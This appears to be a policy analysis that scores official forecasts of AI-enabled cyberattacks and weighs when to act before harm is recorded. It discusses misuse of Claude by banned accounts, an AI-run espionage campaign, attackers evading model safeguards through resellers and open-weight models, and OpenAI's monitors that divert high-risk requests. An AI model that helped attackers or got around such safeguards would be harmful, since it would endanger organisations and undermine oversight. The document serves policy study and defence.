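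**Moving inside networks.** Only 54 of the 832 banned accounts used AI for this work, and it made up only 0.7% of the 13,873 actions that Guru and colleagues recorded, or about 100. Both figures support the January 2024 table, which predicted "minimal uplift" at this stage. But the espionage group used AI for this stage and most of the rest of its attack, within the two years the table covered. If Anthropic's account is right, "minimal uplift" was probably an underestimate for that group.

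How often attackers use AI is also an imperfect measure of uplift, because a single answer might get an attacker past an obstacle that had stopped them for weeks, while many others might help little. The most common use in Anthropic's data was developing tools, where the NCSC had expected only minimal or moderate uplift for most attackers. This is weak evidence that the NCSC ranked the stages wrongly, because 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, a product for programming. The sample would therefore contain a lot of programming whatever attackers were doing with other companies' models.

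Attacks on Britain did become more frequent. Insurance Journal's *UK Says Iran, China Drive Regular Significant Cyberattacks* (2026) reports 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, more than double the previous year's number. These are attacks that seriously affect a large organisation or put the government or essential services at risk.

The January 2024 assessment had said that more numerous, complex and damaging attacks would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively. This is a poor test, because attacks can increase for many other reasons. HSToday's *Cyberattacks increase over 50% in past year, UK security agency says* lists the theft of data on all 6.5 million members of the Co-op, a British retailer, among the costly cases of the year it covers, but a theft of that size does not require AI.

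Constantin reports 80 nationally significant incidents for the year to August 2026, down 61% from the year before. Under the proposed test, that fall would suggest that attackers had largely stopped benefiting from AI, but Anthropic's data showed them using it for riskier work at the time.

The two totals may also count different things. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances* reports that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, described the number of incidents as "fairly steady" in April 2026, almost eight months into the reporting year. A steady rate would already have produced about 130 incidents by then, so the full-year total could not be 80 unless the agency changed how it counts or Horne was describing something else. The fall is therefore not reliable evidence for either sceptics or alarmists.

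The agency wrongly expected the need for training data to limit advanced uses to a few attackers, so it underestimated how many could benefit. The espionage group used a general-purpose product, and the attackers of autumn 2026 used cheap open-weight models. Neither needed a private collection of malware, because the developers' ordinary training had already given the models much of the relevant skill.

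Expertise was also a weaker barrier than expected, at least in Anthropic's data. The correlation between an account holder's technical skill and the rest of their risk score was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The May 2025 version of the judgement is harder to refute entirely because it concerned AI's "full potential", and well-funded states may still get more out of AI than anyone else does.

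In its annual reviews of 2025 and 2026, the NCSC reported that attackers were using AI to improve existing tactics. The agency was assessing its own forecast, but Guru and colleagues provide some independent evidence. All 13,873 actions they recorded fitted a category in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of known attack methods.

But that result follows partly from the procedure, which assigns actions to existing categories. The catalogue had no category for an AI system that directs a whole attack and decides what to do next, and Guru and colleagues consider this the main feature of the most dangerous cases. The espionage group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts did. The judgement is therefore right about the individual steps of an attack, but less informative about how attackers combine them, which is what has changed most.

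The NCSC's prediction about criminals' use of models and testing tools is its most impressive success, because it was specific and events matched it within 18 months. The attackers in the autumn used frameworks originally made for authorised security testing, and ran them with open-weight models or bought access to commercial models from illegal resellers. The match is imperfect in one respect, because the agency had expected criminals to get around a company's safeguards, and someone who downloads a model does not have to.

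The agency's November account supports the prediction about scale, since the frameworks search quickly and exhaustively and cost little to run. It does not support the prediction about avoiding detection, because the frameworks make enough noise for defenders to notice them easily. Attackers clearly want help with evasion, since 84% of the accounts in Anthropic's data had used AI for some form of it. The agency warns that future frameworks may be quieter, and the period its prediction covers has not ended.

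**Fully automated advanced attacks.** The NCSC judged the "development" of such attacks unlikely "to 2027". Whether this judgement proves correct depends on three terms that the NCSC did not define. "To 2027" could mean until the first day of that year or the last. "Advanced" could exclude an automated break-in that uses a forgotten password. "Development" could cover a demonstration as well as a crime.

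The December 2026 tests on the Zero Energy range come close to refuting the claim if demonstrations count, because OpenAI's models completed a long attack there without help. If only attacks on real victims count, the claim still stands on the public record. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that AI had carried out alone. Miessler's count of 79 attacks from 2026 does not settle the question, because it combines attacks in which AI did much of the work with those in which it did all of it.

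Too few of these judgements are settled to show whether the NCSC's probabilities were well calibrated. Where the agency was wrong, it, like the people who forecast benchmark scores, underestimated what models would soon be able to do, both inside networks and without special training data. It was more accurate when it predicted that the attacks would involve little novelty.

### Old weaknesses and basic security

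The sceptics' best evidence is this same lack of novelty. The NCSC found no new weaknesses in the autumn attacks and judged nearly all of the attacks preventable. It also found that the tools the AI agents used gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker lacked. In the year to August 2026, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of a valid account.

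These findings are strong evidence against the prediction that AI would have made established defences useless by now. They also suggest that criminals do not yet commonly use the best models' ability to find unknown vulnerabilities. In late October, companies and governments hurried to install updates after researchers used AI to find two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of websites depend on. Although the discovery was not an attack, it showed what attackers might do.

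The findings are much weaker evidence against an increase in ordinary attacks. If 5% of 10,000 organisations have left a key exposed online, an attacker with time to check 200 of them will find about ten keys, while one whose software checks them all will find 500. The second attacker has 50 times as many victims without using any new weakness, and every victim could have prevented the break-in.

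The agency also has an interest in saying that AI is dangerous but basic precautions work, because it exists partly to persuade organisations to improve their security. This is no reason to reject the finding, which agrees with Anthropic's data on techniques, but numbers would make it more convincing. The NCSC gave support in 337 incidents in the year to August 2026. If it published how many of these involved AI agents, and did so every year, readers could judge the size of the "marked rise".

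The noisiness of the frameworks also supports the sceptics, because if attacks of this kind are easy to detect, few can have escaped notice before September. The earlier lack of reports is then good evidence that such attacks were rare. This reasoning doesn't apply to quieter attacks, which investigators could have missed throughout.

### A steady share of a growing total

Sceptics can also point to figures on software flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the number recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Yet the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

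AI appears to have greatly increased the number of flaws discovered, and even if the share that attackers exploit stays constant, the danger grows because the number exploited rises with the total. The total for 2025 was no more than about 50,000, so the number of exploited flaws would have risen from about 700 to 1,400.

| Flaws recorded | Share exploited | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1.4% | 700 |
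| 100,000 | 1.4% | 1,400 |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.7% | 700 |

The share of flaws exploited would have had to halve for the number exploited to stay the same. If flaws continue to appear at the same pace until the end of the year, the total will reach about 114,000 and the number exploited about 1,600.

The number of exploited flaws matters more to a defender than the share. A company whose software contained 1% of the exploited flaws would have had seven to fix urgently in 2025 and 14 in 2026. If its staff could make ten urgent fixes a year, they would have fixed all seven in 2025 but left four flaws open in 2026.

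The doubling does not show that attacks doubled, because each flaw counts once whether attackers used it against one company or 10,000. This may be why officials could still report no matching rise in exploitation in early November. The doubling also does not show that attackers used AI, since they might simply have chosen from a longer list of flaws that defenders had found with AI.

The share of recorded flaws that are exploited could still rise for 2026, because attackers have had only weeks to exploit those recorded in October. AI may also find many minor flaws that no attacker wants, which would lower the share. The share has stayed level while the total has doubled, which suggests that the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled too. Sceptics can fairly say that most recorded flaws never harm anyone, as was true before, but the steady share doesn't show that the danger from flaws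 has stayed the same.

### Forecasts that are still open

In June 2026, the heads of six cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. It states that advanced models will probably exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

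Events since then are consistent with the warning. Within six months, the NCSC had reported the rise in attacks, and OpenAI's models had solved a cyber range that the AI Security Institute had expected to remain unsolved for much longer. But the statement can't be scored for accuracy, because it gives no probability, no final date and no description of what a transformed capability would look like. If little had happened by December, its supporters could have said that "months" might mean 18. It was meant to persuade business leaders to act, and most of it is advice, such as installing updates faster. As a forecast, it adds little to the assessments that the NCSC had already published.

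The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* extends that series to 2028, and the agency's other publications of 2026 contain several judgements for the same period:

- At least one ransomware attack that uses AI-powered malware will highly likely hit critical national infrastructure by 2028, as Constantin reports.
- By then, China, Russia and other states will highly likely use AI routinely in cyber operations to achieve their geopolitical goals.
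- Attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, a judgement reported in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*.
- AI will highly likely increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile operations but is unlikely to change attackers' basic goals, according to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026).

The judgement about infrastructure is the most useful because it is about a specific kind of event, but it still needs a definition of "AI-powered malware". If the term covers any malware that an attacker used AI to write part of, almost any new ransomware could qualify, since 560 of the 832 accounts in Anthropic's study had already used Claude to develop malware. The judgement would then predict little more than another ransomware attack on infrastructure. If the malware must use a model to make decisions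 during the attack, the judgement is a much stronger claim, and investigators would need good evidence from the victim's systems to confirm it.

Press reports also state the forecast's probability inconsistently. Constantin's article gives it as "highly likely", while its headline and the ABC News story say "likely". On the yardstick, "highly likely" means about 80–90% and "likely" means about 55–75%. Anyone scoring the forecast later should use the agency's own term.

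The deadline matters about as much. Counting from November 2026, "by 2028" means within about 14 months if it refers to the start of that year and 26 months if it refers to the end. If the chance of the attack is 85% over 26 months, and the monthly chance stays constant until it happens, the chance over 14 months is only about 64%. A critic who declared the forecast wrong on 1 January 2028 might therefore be a year too early.

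No attack in 2027 would still be evidence against the NCSC's forecast. A sceptic might give the attack a 20% chance by the end of 2028, whereas the NCSC's term implies about 85%. On the same assumption about timing, the chance of no attack in the first 14 months would be 89% under the sceptic's forecast and 36% under the NCSC's. If no attack had occurred by January 2028, and investigators would have recognised one, someone who initially thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should lower the NCSC's chance of being right to about 29%.

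The forecast about states will be harder to settle. Governments rarely publish what they know about another country's operations, and "routinely" could mean once a month or in every campaign. The agency also judges it highly likely that China intends to use AI against critical infrastructure, but that intention may never become visible. The third judgement may already have come true, depending on what "at scale" means and whether the systems hit since September count as legacy technology.

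## Whether to act before harm is recorded

Even a correct forecast may not justify a measure that is too expensive, badly aimed or hard to undo. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for evidence that may arrive too late. That choice has to be made separately for each measure. Weak evidence may be enough to justify installing updates faster but far too little to justify withholding a model from the public.

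### The cost comparison

The simplest rule is to act early if

p × H × s > C

where p is the probability of the harm, H is its size, s is the share that the measure would prevent, and C is what the measure costs. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI-enabled attacks will do $500 million of damage to an industry, and a shared defence would prevent 40% of it. The expected saving is $20 million, so the defence is worth building for $15 million but not for $50 million.

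The same rule shows how much evidence is needed to justify a measure. The defence breaks even when p equals C / (H × s), which is 1% at a cost of $2 million, 7.5% at $15 million and 25% at $50 million. Under this rule, two people who agree that the chance is 10% can disagree about a measure only if they disagree about its cost, its effectiveness or the size of the harm. People may also reasonably pay more than the expected saving to avoid a disaster they could not recover from, as they do when they buy insurance.

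### The value of waiting

The rule compares acting now with never acting. Critics who call a measure premature usually have a third option in mind: wait, learn more and then decide. Waiting saves the whole cost of the measure if the threat turns out not to exist, but allows some damage before the defence is ready if the threat is real.

Suppose a year's wait would show for certain whether the threat is real, and would let through a share d of the damage that the defence could have prevented. Acting now is then better only if

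p × H × s × d > (1 − p) × C

The left side is the expected damage from delay, and the right side is the expected waste on a threat that does not exist. If d is 50% in the example, the two sides are $10 million and $13.5 million, so waiting is better even though the defence passed the first test. This is a strong version of the prematurity objection because it applies even if we accept the forecast.

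The result changes if some of the money is recoverable, or if waiting a year would reveal less than expected. Suppose a real threat would produce five attacks a year on average, each with a 10% chance of being publicly recorded. The chance of at least one recorded attack within the year would then be only 39%. After a year with no recorded attacks, the defence would no longer be worth its cost, so a decision-maker who had waited would not build it, even if the threat was real.

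| Situation | Expected gain from acting now | Expected gain from waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| A year settles the question | $5.0m | $8.5m |
| A year settles it, and half the cost is recoverable if there is no threat | $11.8m | $8.5m |
| A real threat has a 39% chance of becoming visible within the year | $5.0m | $3.3m |

Someone who recommends waiting should therefore be able to say what they expect to learn, and by when.

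### Growth during the lead time

The damage caused by a delay depends on how long the defence takes to build and how fast the threat grows in the meantime. Suppose the defence takes 18 months to build and the time horizon of the best models doubles every five months. The time horizon will double 3.6 times while the defence is being built, which is about a 12-fold increase. If the best models can handle one-hour tasks when the work begins, they will handle 12-hour tasks when it ends.

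Published doubling times range from just under five months to just under ten. The table shows how much the horizon grows during four lead times at roughly those two rates.

| Lead time | Growth if the horizon doubles every 5 months | Growth if it doubles every 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.15-fold | 1.07-fold |
| 6 months | 2.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 18 months | 12-fold | 3.5-fold |
| 36 months | 147-fold | 12-fold |

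A company that can install an update within a month can reasonably wait for evidence of an attack, but a hospital group that needs three years to replace old equipment should start before there is any, whichever rate is right.

By the same calculation, if the defence has to be ready when models can handle 40-hour tasks, and the horizon doubles every five months, builders have to start work when the horizon reaches 3.3 hours. The best models in the Lyptus study were already close to that by February 2026. At the slower rate, builders could wait until 11.5 hours. They could also start later if they expected most attackers to use open-weight models. If those models lag the best closed models by six months, work could start when the closed models reach about 7.6 hours, assuming the faster rate.

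The length of tasks grows twelvefold here, but the damage may grow much less if something else limits attackers, such as a shortage of staff to negotiate ransoms. Critics can also argue that, because growth is fast, a defence designed for today's models may not suit the models that exist when it is finished. In January 2024 the NCSC expected attackers to need private collections of malware for the most advanced uses of AI. If a government had spent 18 months restricting such collections, attackers could have ignored the restrictions. Long lead times are therefore a better argument for general defences, which work against many kinds of attack, than for measures aimed at one predicted method.

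### The dispute over California's 2024 bill

The objection that it is too early to act was raised against California's Senate Bill 1047. The bill covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm and take reasonable steps to reduce that risk.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, opposed the bill in a letter to Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it. She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models caused mass casualties or created weapons, while discrimination and misinformation were already doing harm (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also argued that developers did not yet have a standardised test for whether a model could cause critical harm, although the bill made them liable on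 that basis. She expected developers to stop releasing open-weight models, and noted that a federal agency had just advised monitoring such models instead of restricting them.

Other opponents made similar arguments, including eight Democrats from California's congressional delegation (Roll Call, 2024) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which called the requirements "premature". Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) supported the bill, describing it in *Letter to CA state leadership* as "the bare minimum for effective regulation".

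In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Lofgren that the dangers were concrete and gave the example of cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banking system. He pointed out that the largest developers had already promised to run safety tests, and argued that a legislature that waited for complete standards would never pass anything.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that California might need its own rules. He objected that the bill selected models by cost and computing power, although smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. Unlike Lofgren, who wanted evidence of harm, Newsom was willing to act on evidence about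 where capabilities were heading, which researchers have since tried to supply with time-horizon studies.

Lofgren's description of the evidence was fair for August 2024. The first public report of a largely automated intrusion came 15 months after her letter, and nobody has yet recorded an attack of the kind Wiener described. Lofgren's point about missing tests is stronger than her point about missing harm. It makes no sense to hold a developer liable for failing a test that does not exist, however real the danger is. But the lack of good tests is a reason to develop them, and outsiders can do that only with information and access that the companies control.

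### Rules that produce information

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied to the objection by arguing that a high standard of evidence can prevent people from gathering the evidence it demands. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers tend to study what is easy to measure. A clean safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. At 95% confidence, nine successes rule out only a failure rate above about 28% per flight.

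Casper and colleagues distinguished two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs the procedures they follow, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Food law contains both, since it bans some ingredients and requires labels that list the rest. Casper and colleagues argued that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner.

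Better reporting should appeal to people who prefer to wait. In the earlier example, a real threat had a 39% chance of becoming visible within the year, and waiting was worth $3.3 million. If better reporting raised the chance of recording each attack from 10% to 50%, a real threat would become visible 92% of the time, and waiting would be worth $7.8 million, more than the $5 million from acting now. Anyone who opposes a costly defence because the evidence is thin should therefore be willing to pay up to $4.5 million for the reporting, the amount it adds to the value of waiting.

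Casper and colleagues considered the objection that process rules are burdensome and lead to stricter ones. They replied that the leading developers had already committed to the most demanding steps, and that disclosure would lead to stricter rules only if the information persuaded lawmakers. The first reply works better for large companies than for small ones, which may have made no such commitments. The two kinds of rule can also be hard to separate. Senate Bill 1047 required testing, which produces information, but it also required developers to act on the results and made them liable.

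They also compared calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries' efforts to delay regulation. The comparison is a good reason to check who is asking for delay and what they stand to gain. It can't show that the evidence on AI is sufficient, because people who gain from delay are sometimes right that the evidence is weak.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took a position between the two camps. They argued that evidence should include modelling, simulations and historical comparison as well as observed harm, and pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. They told policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what earlier technology made possible. They endorsed no particular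 bill, but favoured public disclosure, independent testing and a system for reporting harm.

The nuclear comparison supports the principle better than it supports any forecast about hacking. Physicists can calculate the energy of an explosion from well-tested theory, but no comparable theory connects a benchmark score with the damage from attacks, and existing estimates of that connection are very uncertain. A closer parallel is Google's 2025 report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks, which Bommasani and colleagues included in their collection of warning signs. Google set the threshold below the level at which a model could cut the cost of a high-impact attack about tenfold, so that passing the threshold would leave time to prepare.

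### Deciding the response in advance

An early-warning threshold is useful only if people have decided what to do when a model passes it. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani and 16 others, 2024) proposed a blueprint that would match possible developments to policy responses. As Casper and colleagues quote it, the article also held that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers commit heavily.

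Transformer, a publication about AI policy, noted that the blueprint resembles an if-then commitment, the kind of promise developers make in their safety frameworks. People who disagree about when, or whether, the capability will arrive can still agree on such a promise. If it never arrives, the developer will only have done the planning and regular tests.

The weakness is timing, since Transformer warned that legislation might take another 24 months after a model crossed the line. With a five-month doubling time, the horizon would grow 28-fold in that time, before anyone had begun to build the defence. Transformer therefore favoured legally requiring companies to write such commitments and honour them, but thought it too early for the law to dictate their content. That division makes sense for hacking, where tests have become outdated within months.

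### Three decades of "cyber Pearl Harbor"

The critics' best evidence is historical. Lawson (2011), in *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, collected predictions of catastrophic cyberattacks going back to 1994, when the futurist Alvin Toffler wrote that hostile states or terrorists could shut down the American banking system by computer. The speaker of Estonia's parliament compared a wave of cyberattacks on the country in 2007 to a nuclear explosion, but a scientist at the NATO cyber defence centre there later described their immediate effects as "minimal" or "nonexistent".

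Lawson also doubted that a successful attack on infrastructure would lead to social collapse. Military theorists of the 1920s had expected bombing to paralyse industrial societies, but those societies held up much better than expected. He thought doom scenarios encouraged centralised and military control, and he recommended resilience, meaning the ability to keep going and recover after an attack.

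Brito and Watkins (2011), in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, focused on the quality of the evidence. They used the term "threat inflation" for attempts by elites to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify, and compared the debate with the US government's case for invading Iraq. Their main example was a 2008 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which cited hundreds of thousands of probes of Defense Department computers by outsiders each day. Brito and Watkins likened a probe to trying a doorknob, which does not show that anyone got in. They also warned that companies selling protection had an interest in stimulating demand for it.

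CSIS itself later published one of the bluntest dismissals of such warnings. In *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* (2020), James Lewis wrote that no catastrophic attack had occurred despite 25 years of predictions. Someone who wrote one of the first warnings said, when asked, that he had hoped to scare people into action. Lewis attributed the absence of such attacks mainly to motive, since the states capable of one feared retaliation and skilled criminals saw little profit in it. For over a decade, people had also predicted that other groups would gain the ability within two or three years.

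False warnings can also do harm. *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, by Lawson and Michael Middleton, traced 25 years of the Pearl Harbor analogy and reported many commentators' view that a fixation on physical destruction left the United States watching for the wrong threat when Russia interfered in the 2016 election. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) similarly argued that such warnings distract from ransomware, espionage and other everyday threats.

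This record is strong evidence against confident predictions of catastrophe. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 30% every year, the odds of going 25 years without one would have been about one in 7,500. The record is much weaker evidence against a small risk, since a yearly chance of 2% would leave 25 quiet years 60% of the time. It also provides little evidence about whether AI will change the capabilities and motives Lewis relied on. A cheap, capable model could give advanced skills to people who do not fear retaliation, although the failed predictions about non-state groups relied on the same assumption.

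Today's warnings about AI have better support in some respects. Government testers who sell no security products have measured the rise in AI's hacking skill, and attackers have used AI in recorded intrusions. But Brito and Watkins's demand for evidence that the public can check is still relevant. Outsiders cannot verify how much of the 2025 espionage campaign was automated, and the NCSC has not published a count of the attacks behind its "marked rise". The demand is most relevant to predictions of large-scale harm, because no such harm has been recorded yet.

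The critics also recommend some action before a catastrophe. Lawson wanted investment in resilience, and Chatham House wanted wider use of basic security measures. They reject using worst cases to justify expensive or intrusive measures.

### How OpenAI planned from the trend

OpenAI is the clearest example of a company acting on rising scores. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (10 December 2025) reported that the capture-the-flag scores of the company's models had risen from 27% to 76% in three months. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and began to plan "as though each new model could reach 'High'" on its scale of cybersecurity risk. A model rated High can develop working zero-day attacks against well-defended systems or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions.

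The rise by itself was weak evidence because it compared only two models on one kind of test. The pace also could not last, since a score gaining 49 points every three months would reach 100% about six weeks later. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) noted that OpenAI had not said when it expected its first model rated High for cybersecurity. But it also reported that OpenAI had issued a similar warning about biological weapons in June 2025 and released a model that it rated High for that risk the next month.

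OpenAI could not wait for certainty, because the safeguards had to work on the day of release. In the *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card*, OpenAI rated that model below High but expected later ones to cross the threshold soon. On 5 February 2026, eight weeks after the December announcement, it released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* states that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

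This reverses the usual burden of proof. OpenAI's rule required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex unless tests could show that it was below the threshold, whereas a rule that required proof of danger would have allowed its release without them. OpenAI's choice is reasonable when a false alarm does little harm. The company could relax the monitoring later if the model proved weaker than feared, but it could not undo an attack.

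By August the same reasoning applied to the top level of the scale, "Critical". A model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find and exploit zero-days in many hardened real-world systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a single broad instruction. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out this level for a coming model called Astra. The company had concluded this the night before, after a few days of tests. It isolated its test environments, monitored every autonomous use of the model, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the stricter security requirements.

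OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, 25 days after the warning. The company's own later tests therefore justified the precaution, and Astra's success on the Zero Energy range also supports it. Waiting for confirmation would have left a Critical model under weaker controls for those 25 days.

The release of GPT-6 Astra shows the limits of a company's own thresholds. In December, Axios had described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe to release publicly. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the broad release of GPT-6 Astra, with significantly stronger protections. Those protections may be good enough, but anyone who took the threshold as a promise not to release would have been wrong. A threshold settles a dispute in advance only if the response is as specific as the trigger and someone other than the developer can check both.

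The sequence also shows how little notice a trend can give. OpenAI went from planning for High to confirming Critical in under nine months. That was long enough for a company to add monitoring and access controls to its own products, but a defence that takes 18 months to put in place would have been less than half finished, even if work had begun on the day of the December announcement.

### What restrictions cost defenders

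Restrictions on what models may do in security work also affect defenders, who need many of the same abilities as attackers. OpenAI acknowledged in its December announcement that no system could guarantee to prevent all misuse "without severely impacting defensive uses". An assessment of these restrictions is therefore incomplete if it counts only the attackers they block.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes one compromise, in which automated monitors look for suspicious activity and send high-risk requests to a less capable model. The company expects this to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but the burden on defenders could still be large. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 10,000 are defenders and 100 are attackers. If the monitors divert 90% of the attackers and 20% of the defenders, they affect about 0.2% of all users, but 2,000 of the 2,090 people affected, or 96%,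 are defenders.

Verification can reduce the number of security workers wrongly diverted. OpenAI offers trusted access, which gives people more of a model's abilities if they show that they do defensive work. If 80% of the security workers in the example obtained it, the number wrongly diverted would fall from 2,000 to 400. Those left out would probably include many volunteers and small organisations, which have less time for paperwork and often weaker defences. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits to developers who use its models for cyber defence.

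Restricting access to AI models can also hinder defenders, which can cancel the benefit. If a restriction prevents $20 million of attacks but leaves flaws unfixed that later cause $15 million of damage, its net benefit is $5 million, so it isn't worthwhile if it costs $6 million. Attackers can also switch to open-weight models or buy access from illegal resellers. Law-abiding defenders are more likely to comply, so the restriction may increasingly disadvantage them over time.

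### Matching measures to the evidence

The measures under discussion differ in what they cost and how easily someone can reverse them, so they need different amounts of evidence.

| Measure | Main cost | How easy to reverse | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster patching and basic security | Staff time, occasional outages | Rarely any need to | Ordinary attacks are enough |
| Monitoring and incident reporting | Paperwork, some loss of privacy | Easy | A plausible threat and rising test scores |
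| Staged access | Delay and checks for honest users | Easy for a closed model | Tests that cannot rule out serious help to attackers |
| Limits on release | Lost benefits for everyone, including defenders | Easy for a company, slow for a law | Strong evidence of added danger that lighter measures cannot contain |

Faster patching can be worth its cost even if a wave of AI-enabled attacks is unlikely. Suppose it costs an industry $12 million and prevents $10 million of damage from ordinary attacks. If it would also prevent $200 million of damage in such a wave, a 1% chance of the wave is enough to cover the remaining $2 million.

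Monitoring prevents little damage directly, but it improves later decisions. The case for it is strongest while people still disagree about the threat, and rising scores are enough reason to start. The monitoring has to collect useful information, though, because requiring companies to file reports that nobody reads costs money without informing anyone.

Staged access gives defenders a new model before the general public gets it. Its benefit depends on how quickly flaws can be fixed and the fixes installed. Suppose a model can find 600 flaws in widely used software, and the makers fix 100 a month. Six months of early access would let them fix all 600. But if customers take four months to install each update, only the first 200 fixes would be in place when the model became public. Faster patching would therefore make staged access more valuable. A longer delay would also allow more fixes to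 be installed, but it would keep the model from the public for longer.

Limits on release need the most evidence because they take a useful tool away from everyone. They also achieve less as other developers catch up. If an equally capable open-weight model will appear in six months, withholding a closed one gives defenders at most six more months to prepare, and the limit is worth the loss of the tool only if they can do enough in that time.

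Critics of new laws argue that people should avoid irreversible steps while they are still learning. The same argument supports a short delay for testing before a developer releases the weights of an unusually capable model, because the developer can still release the model later but cannot recall copies once they are published. It does not support a permanent ban, which would give up the benefits to defenders without waiting to learn anything.
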